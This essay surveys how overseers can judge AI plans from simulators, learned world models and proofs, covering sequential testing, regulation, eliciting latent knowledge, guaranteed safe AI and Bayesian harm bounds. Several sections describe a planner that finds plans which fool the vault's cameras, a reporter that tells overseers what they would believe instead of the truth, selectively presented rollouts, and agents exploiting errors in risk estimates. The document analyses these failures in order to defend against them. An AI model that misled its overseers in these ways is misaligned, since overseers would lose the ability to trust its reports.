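Real trials are expensive, so engineers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But an ordinary confidence interval isn't reliable if they use it to decide when to stop. If an engineer runs a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first positive result, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 19 percent.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulators with a method that stays valid however often someone looks. It treats testing as gambling. To test whether the true success rate is some value μ₀, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets on each real trial before it happens. If y is the result, the gambler's money is multiplied by

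1 + λ(y − μ₀),

where λ sets the size and direction of the bet. If μ₀ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching £20 is therefore good evidence against μ₀. The 95 percent interval contains every value against which the gambler hasn't yet reached £20.

The simulators only choose the bets. If m is their combined estimate of the average result and v their estimate of its variance, Chen and Weng set

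λ = (m − μ₀)/(v + (m − μ₀)²),

with a limit that keeps the gambler from going broke. Suppose μ₀ is 0.95 and a good simulator gives m = 0.70 and v = 0.21. Then λ is about −0.92, so each success multiplies the money by 0.954 and each failure by 1.87. After 20 grips with six failures, the gambler has about £22, and the engineer can reject 0.95 and stop.

A bad simulator can make the interval useless but not invalid, because the bets are fair under the true rate whatever their size. If the only simulator gives m = 0.95, then λ is zero for μ₀ = 0.95, so the gambler never bets against that value and no number of dropped fruits will exclude it. Chen and Weng reduce this risk by using several simulators and shifting weight towards those that best predict the real results. They tried the method only on synthetic examples. Engineers can stop the trials whenever they like, but they can't change the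 policy halfway through, because the method assumes that the true success rate stays the same.

This method is easier to use than SureSim because it needs only each simulator's average and variance, not paired individual trials. Without the pairing, though, it can't benefit from a simulator that predicts which particular fruits will slip.

### Failures too rare to see

Neither method does much for rare failures. If failures have probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence, which is approximately

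p = 3/n.

By the rule of three, 300 real trials with no failures put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 percent. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent. Showing that jams happen less than once in 100,000 grips takes about 300,000 grips without a jam.

Suppose the fruit robot's model also shows no jams in a million simulated grips. The measured gap and the corrected estimate are both zero, but the 300 paired trials can't rule out jams in up to about 1 percent of the grips that the model shows as safe. Running more simulations doesn't lower that bound.

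They could lower it if they knew the model predicts nearly all jams. To show at 95 percent confidence that it predicts at least 95 percent of them, they would need about 59 real jams, and the model would have to have predicted all of them. If one grip in a thousand jams, collecting that many would take about 59,000 grips. Staging jams would be faster, but staged jams may not resemble the ones that happen on their own.

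Robot models give particular reason to doubt this because they learn mostly from successes. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examines their insensitivity to failure by checking whether a model's prediction for actions that failed looks more like a recorded success than the recorded failure. Further training made one model respond more to altered actions on an unfamiliar coffee-mug task. The paper cautions that this measures sensitivity to actions and does not verify that the model detects failures.

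Simulation is much more useful for finding failures. If one fast grip in a thousand jams, 300 random real grips have a 74 percent chance of missing the problem. Suppose rollouts suggest that very ripe plums jam the gripper, and one in ten of them really does. Thirty real grips of very ripe plums would then have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one jam. If the simulated failure isn't real, the engineers have lost only 30 grips. Google used its Veo simulator this way in safety tests.

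To turn such a finding into a failure rate, they also need to know how common very ripe plums are and how often the robot jams on everything else. Searching the rollouts can't find failures the model never represents, such as a jam caused by a loose leaf. Only real trials, or knowledge of how the gripper works, can reveal those. Humphreys's objection that a success rate ignores how bad the errors are applies strongly here, because the failures that matter most may be missing from both the records and the rollouts.

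### How regulators judge a simulator

Engineers had to decide when to trust simulators long before learned world models existed. They usually assess a simulator's credibility for a stated use, and require more evidence when more depends on the result. Under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' V&V 40 standard, which many medical device makers follow, the evidence required depends on how much the simulation influences a decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

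UN Regulation No. 171, on driver-assistance systems, takes a similar approach. Its annex on virtual testing, in the version on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, recommends that manufacturers

- define what the simulator is for and where it stops being reliable;
- test the code, estimate numerical errors and find out which inputs affect the results most;
- compare simulated with physical tests, using measures and thresholds chosen for the purpose;
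- estimate the uncertainty from the input data, the parameters and the structure of the model, and add safety margins to match;
- keep a record of which version of the software produced each result.

An assessor may audit all this, and may ask for repeat tests if the simulated and physical results don't agree well enough. Most of the annex uses "should" rather than "must".

Rules for self-driving vehicles are newer. In June 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted common requirements for automated driving, which include strict credibility criteria for virtual testing tools (UN News, 2026). The requirements are in UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, No. 26. Regulation No. 185 takes effect in January 2027, according to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software.

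In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, Elliot London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, writes that the draft global regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to document their simulators' scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, and to explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The draft sets no required level of accuracy, but quality should be in proportion to the risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told a UNECE meeting in March that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. Monitoring is important for finding rare failures because a fleet in service encounters far more situations than any test programme.

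### What the rules mean for learned simulators

Regulation No. 171's provisions on verification, validation and uncertainty contain no separate rules for learned simulators, and the duties London describes are also general. A manufacturer that tests with a learned world model would therefore have to meet the same requirements as one that uses a physics engine. Some are easy to meet, such as Regulation No. 171's requirement that a simulator with random elements allow exact reruns, which a developer can usually arrange by saving the random seed.

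Others suit learned models poorly. A learned model is opaque, so checking its code reveals less and discrepancies are harder to explain. The maker of a physics engine can often state its limits as ranges of speed or friction, but a learned model can fail when conditions it has seen separately occur together for the first time. Regulation No. 171 suggests comparing different modelling approaches to estimate structural uncertainty, and training several networks on the same records is not enough for that. Each round of retraining also produces a new version, which someone has to check against reality again.

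UNECE's groups plan further work on credibility and testing in the next phase, according to October 2026 documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In the same month, Japan proposed studying driving systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, because their reasoning is hard to inspect and their behaviour is hard to reproduce. That proposal concerns the AI that drives the car, not a learned simulator used to test it. Another group is considering virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones under other UN vehicle rules. Its open questions include credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

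## What an overseer can conclude from a rollout or a proof about the model

A rollout predicts what cameras, sensors or screens will show, but an overseer deciding whether to approve a plan may care about something that none of them show. Suppose the camera above the fruit robot's crate shows only the top layer. Even if a world model predicted every image from that camera perfectly, the overseer couldn't tell whether the plums underneath were bruised. Real trials wouldn't help if engineers scored them from the same camera.

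*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, similarly concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe to use, because errors in what a system observes, remembers or evaluates can also lead to unsafe decisions.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary vault that holds a diamond to study the problem. An AI system operates the vault's many devices, and their combined effects are too complicated for people to follow. The system's world model takes recent camera video and a sequence of actions, and predicts the video that will follow. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system's planner searches for actions that lead to such videos. Most of these videos show the diamond on its pedestal because it is safe, but some show it there even though it is gone.

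The world model makes no mistake in either case, since its task is to predict the video. Suppose the planner considers 100,000 plans, of which 10 keep the diamond safe and another 40 lose it but lead to the same video. A planner that picks at random among those 50 will lose the diamond four times in five, and predicting the video more accurately won't change that.

Extra cameras would probably reduce the number of misleading plans. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough planner might find plans whose real effects none of the sensors register.

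### Two reporters with the same training record

The model presumably has to represent somewhere in its computation that the diamond is gone in order to predict a picture that still shows it. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge and propose extracting it with a "reporter", an extra output that reads the model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully when people can't tell.

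Two kinds of reporter would score perfectly in that training. A direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond's location in the model's computation and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

| Where the diamond is | What a viewer would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
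| In the room | In the room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | Gone | No | No | Yes |
| Gone | In the room | No | Yes | No |

The last row is missing from the training data because developers can label a case only if they know the answer. It is missing from any held-out test for the same reason. If L is the set of labelled cases, both reporters predict every label in L with certainty, so Bayes's rule gives

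P(translator | L) / P(simulator | L) = P(translator) / P(simulator).

A million more labelled cases would not change that ratio. The two models of the conveyor belt had the same problem, but an engineer could resolve it by turning the motor to setting 4 and measuring. Here, nobody knows how to label the cases that would settle the question. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and therefore fits the data better than the translator.

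None of this shows that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. The network's inductive bias might favour the translator, but an overseer couldn't confirm that by testing the reporter on more cases with known answers.

### Attempts to separate the reporters

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a game in which one player proposes a method and the other looks for a plausible case where it would produce the wrong reporter. One such case is enough to reject the method. This standard is strict, and some of the rejected methods might work well in practice.

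One idea is to have a person operate the vault in ways that other people would misread, and then label the result. The labels then include cases where the truth differs from what a viewer would believe, so a reporter that simply simulates a human viewer gets them wrong. But a reporter that drew every conclusion a person could draw from the video would still match the labels. It would give wrong answers later, when an outcome depended on physics that no person understands.

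AI assistants might teach people the physics they lack, but learning to explain may take much more compute than learning to predict. For instance, a network that predicts how a protein folds may take far less compute to train than one that can also tell people why it folds that way. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds little to the compute needed for training, since developers will otherwise be tempted to skip it.

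People could also skip the explanation and adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model may have no part that corresponds to a diamond. If the model tracked only atoms, somebody would still have to say which arrangements of atoms count as the diamond being in the room, and a trained network may be much messier. Christiano and colleagues call the search for this correspondence "ontology identification" and regard it as a central part of the problem.

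Other proposals keep the same data and penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have:

- **Complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary may grow with the size of the world model, and the model of human reasoning doesn't, so for a large enough world model the simulator could be the simpler of the two.
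- **Computing time.** A translator can reuse conclusions that the world model has already reached, while a simulator has to reason afresh from the video. This fails if the training questions are easy for the simulator too. Christiano and colleagues find the idea more hopeful than the others before it, and leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of questions could make it work.
- **Inconsistency.** Two nearly identical scenes may differ only in whether a viewer could notice a theft. A reporter that announces the theft in one scene and denies it in the other looks suspicious. To avoid this, a bad reporter would have to take the other scenes into account before answering, which makes its task harder.

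Research since then has shown that a network's internal activity can contain a correct answer when its output is wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activity, usually recovered the correct answer regardless of the model's output, especially from the middle layers. But the researchers knew the right answers and could check the probes against them. When nobody knows the answer to a question, even a probe that has passed those checks is in the same position as the reporter.

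The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano, Cotra and Xu's report originated, has moved towards finding mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and using them to detect misalignment. Its new executive director describes this plan in *Returning to ARC* and calls it an ambitious bet. ARC has also developed fairly general methods, competitive with random sampling, for estimating certain mathematical averages from the structure of a problem. These methods could eventually help with failures too rare to turn up in a sample, but an overseer can't yet use them to determine which reporter they have.

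### Outcomes too distant to check

Some outcomes are observable but arrive too late to help an overseer judge the model. Suppose a planner recommends an irrigation scheme, and the question is whether the soil will still be fertile in 20 years. A weather centre can check hundreds of forecasts a year, but the overseer of this scheme can check only one, 20 years after the decision, when engineers have probably replaced the model several times.

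Engineers could train a model only on data up to 2006 and compare its predictions for 2026 with the actual soil that year. This is worth doing, but it mainly tests predictions about schemes that people were already building in 2006. Old records also contain less evidence than the number of farms suggests, because the 80 years since 1946 contain only four separate 20-year periods, and changes in climate and markets affect many farms at once.

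Checking the early years of a rollout may not reveal errors in the later ones. In one model, salt in the soil reduces the harvest a little more each year. In another it does the same until year eight, when the salt passes a threshold and the crop fails. The two models make the same predictions for the first seven years, so checking those years can't show which model is right. An overseer needs a further reason, such as tested soil chemistry, to rule out the threshold before trusting the first model's prediction for year 20.

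The situation can also change because people use the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, the test conditions no longer match those on the road. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create many such unprecedented situations.

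### Rollouts chosen by the system under review

An overseer's evidence is weaker still when the system that proposes a plan also chooses which rollouts to present. Suppose a bad plan succeeds in 20 percent of simulations and a good one in 95 percent. If the system runs 20 rollouts and presents the best, the overseer will see a success for the bad plan with probability

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99,

and for the good plan almost always. The successful rollout therefore favours the good plan by a factor of only about 1.01. A single rollout whose random draws the overseer had fixed in advance would favour it by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. The system doesn't have to be dishonest for this to happen. A designer may simply have written the software to illustrate each plan with its best rollout.

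The overseer can fix the number of rollouts and the starting situations, and insist on seeing every result. That removes the bias in the choice of rollouts but not the optimizer's curse. A separately trained model that the planner has never used gives a fairer test, particularly if its data came from a different source. The test stops being fair once the planner can resubmit, because with enough attempts a bad plan is likely to pass because of one of the second model's errors.

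### Replacing inspection with proof

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't give enough assurance for highly capable AI, and propose what they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. The first is a world model, which here can also be equations that an engineer wrote by hand. The second is a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which proves that the plan meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

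The conveyor belt shows how a proof differs from a set of rollouts. Suppose the model allows each move at motor setting u, from 1 to 3, to advance a crate by 10u cm, give or take 2 cm. The specification requires the crate to stay within 100 cm of the start. For three moves at setting 3, the verifier adds the largest distances the model allows, 32 + 32 + 32 = 96 cm, which is within the limit and completes the proof. The proof covers every outcome the model allows, including combinations that might never appear in a million random rollouts.

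A specification can also refer to things that no camera shows. It can require that the diamond be in the room, not just that a camera show it there, because the model has a variable for the diamond's position. Somebody still has to make sure that this variable corresponds to the real diamond. An engineer who wrote the model by hand can say what each variable stands for. If the model is a trained network, finding the right variable is again the problem of ontology identification.

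### What the proof leaves open

The proof is about the model, and says nothing about whether the model is right. Let p be the verifier's limit on the probability of harm when events stay within what the model describes, and q the probability that they don't. Then

P(harm) ≤ p + q.

If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the limit is about one in a hundred. A proof that lowered p to one in a billion would hardly change it.

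Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about long plans. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven to meet its specification in the model over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a day and ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 97 percent over a month, 69 percent over a year, and less than 0.1 percent over 20 years.

Their answer is to prove the specification for a cautious set of models. When nobody knows how likely various behaviours are, the model can list them without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to check the plan against each one. The belt's records don't cover setting 4, so a cautious model might allow any distance from 0 to 45 cm for a move at that setting. Two moves at setting 4 and one at setting 1 could then carry the crate 45 + 45 + 12 = 102 cm, so the verifier rejects the plan. If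 the belt actually moves 40 cm at setting 4, the crate would have stopped safely at about 90 cm. The set protects the overseer only if it includes the belt's actual behaviour, but the verifier rejects more good plans as the set gets wider.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Most learned world models that robots use are trained black-box simulators, which are at level 1, just above having no explicit model. Higher levels include causal models that experts have fully audited and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law.

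They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This is only partly convincing, because an overseer needs a model that people can audit, and the vault's world model may be accurate enough to plan with even if nobody can read it. Their stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

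### The most pessimistic theory that is still plausible

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a way to build the cautious set from data. They start with a list of theories, each a complete probabilistic account of how the data arise and how likely harm is. Each theory has a prior probability, and Bayes's rule updates it as records come in. To form the set S, rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays in S if its probability is at least α times the total for itself and all the theories above it. If τ* is the true theory, D the data so far and x the action under consideration in its context, then

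P(harm | x, D, τ*) ≤ max over τ in S of P(harm | x, D, τ).

If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of τ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every time and for every action at once.

The proof is short. Unlucky data can lower the probability of the true theory, but the chance that it ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. The same reasoning limits how often a gambler with fair bets can multiply their money by 20. If the drop doesn't happen, the true theory keeps a probability above α. The total it is compared with is at most 1, so it stays in S, and the maximum over S is at least the true theory's own figure.

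The fruit robot's misleading record shows what this can achieve. Count a dropped fruit as harm, and suppose that three theories fit every recorded grip equally well:

| Theory | Prior probability | Chance that the next fast grip fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only speed matters | 90.9% | 5% |
| Operators gripped fast only when fruit was dry | 9% | 30% |
| The gripper's rubber will split at the next grip | 0.1% | 100% |

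The data can't distinguish between the theories, so their probabilities don't change. Averaging over them gives a failure rate of about 7 percent. With α = 0.004, S contains the first two theories and the limit is 30 percent, the true rate. The CURE certificate, computed from the same records, didn't show this. With α = 0.0005, the theory about the rubber also stays in S, the limit becomes 100 percent, and the robot never grips anything fast.

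The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The true theory has to be on the list with a prior above zero, so the method would have missed the problem if nobody had thought of wet fruit. The list can be infinite but has to be countable. The computer has to calculate the probabilities correctly, which is usually intractable for rich sets of theories. α has to be below a number that nobody knows, because it depends on the prior of the true theory. If a million theories start out equally probable and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.00000005, and the method then discards a pessimistic theory only when the data count very heavily against it.

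Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler version for records drawn independently from a fixed distribution. With enough data, an overseer need only consult the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough, and the assumption about the records fails when a planner changes what it does as it learns.

They also find the problem of the two reporters in their own setting. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the records will show harm. As long as the records are correct, the data can't change the theories' relative probability. The cautious method doesn't need to choose between them, because with a small enough α both are likely to stay in S, and an action that either theory predicts will be harmful gets a high limit. But once the records go wrong, the data start to favour the theory about the records.

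Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 possible theories about their rewards. A reward above a threshold set off an explosion that ended the game. With α close to zero, the method rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With middling values, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With large values, it usually underestimated the harm from actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50 percent. A guarantee at δ = 0.05 in this game would require α below about 0.00005, which is so low that the agent can do very little.

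Even knowing the exact risk of each action wasn't enough to prevent explosions when the limit on risk per action was too high. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10 percent risk of an explosion, has a 93 percent chance of causing one. Bengio and colleagues list open problems including how to limit excessive caution, how to approximate the probabilities, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

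### Do proofs reach the physical world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that engineers have never obtained this kind of guarantee for a machine in the physical world. Engineers formally checked the Perseverance rover's landing software for internal bugs, but those checks did not cover the landing itself. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

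Dickson also doubts that anyone can build or initialise the models. Dickson argues that proving a virus harmless would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it is enough to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting its exact value. For the virus, one could check only whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. This cautious check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Martinez Suñe, commenting on Dickson's essay, adds that the aim is to limit the probability of harm, which doesn't require a failure rate of zero.

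These replies answer the demand for a perfect simulation, but they don't show that anybody can build a cautious model that is both true and narrow enough to permit useful actions. A critic commenting on Ammann's reply calls the idea that such models are feasible "risible". The exploding game is some evidence for the critic's view, since even there the settings that gave a guarantee left the agent with little to do.

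Hatfield-Dodds makes the objection most relevant to learned world models in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even with a proof, someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds adds that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for current verification tools. Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that the verifier checks the system's plan and doesn't have to analyse the network that produced it. This reply works when the world model is a compact set of equations, but if the world model is itself a large network, the verifier has to reason about that network.

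*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a way around this. An agent would learn a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it, and the verifier would check the symbolic version, allowing for a measured difference between the two. The measured difference would still depend on coverage. The proposal is a research programme with some partial results.

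Ammann also recommends checking the model while the system runs. If observations depart from what the model allows, a simpler backup controller takes over. The verifier then needs to prove only that the backup could still recover from any state the next step or two might lead to, which is much easier than proving a whole plan safe. The guarantee is conditional on the model, and the monitor tests that condition, which answers the same critic's objection that a guarantee would make monitoring pointless. However, a monitor can't detect a departure that no sensor records, or undo an irreversible action.

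Dickson's last objection is that an overseer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. In response, Ammann proposes combining proofs with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann says the approach suits areas with solid scientific understanding and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains, but isn't promising for chatbots.

### How far the work had got by late 2026

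The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024. It set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical areas behind a verified "gatekeeper", and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only in this way.

The programme has since changed direction. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, reports in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went to mathematical tools instead. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become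 less likely.

The revised programme runs until the end of 2027 and starts with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in real use are correct. Physical systems such as power grids come later, as the tools mature. For climate models, epidemiology and other sciences where causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests the goal may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent, although a consistent model can still be wrong about what will happen.

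Starting with software makes sense because a program's code determines most of what it does, so the model in the proof can be very close to the real program. seL4, the formally verified core of an operating system, is a strong precedent. It withstood attacks by security experts on real systems that used it, including a helicopter.

One target of the new projects is software that confines AI agents. Suppose an agent proposes to tidy a server, and its world model predicts that no important file will be lost. An overseer could ask for a proof that the server's access controls prevent the agent from deleting any backup, whatever commands it issues. That proof would rely on the operating system and hardware behaving as described, but not on the agent's rollout. It would not show whether the tidying will do any good.
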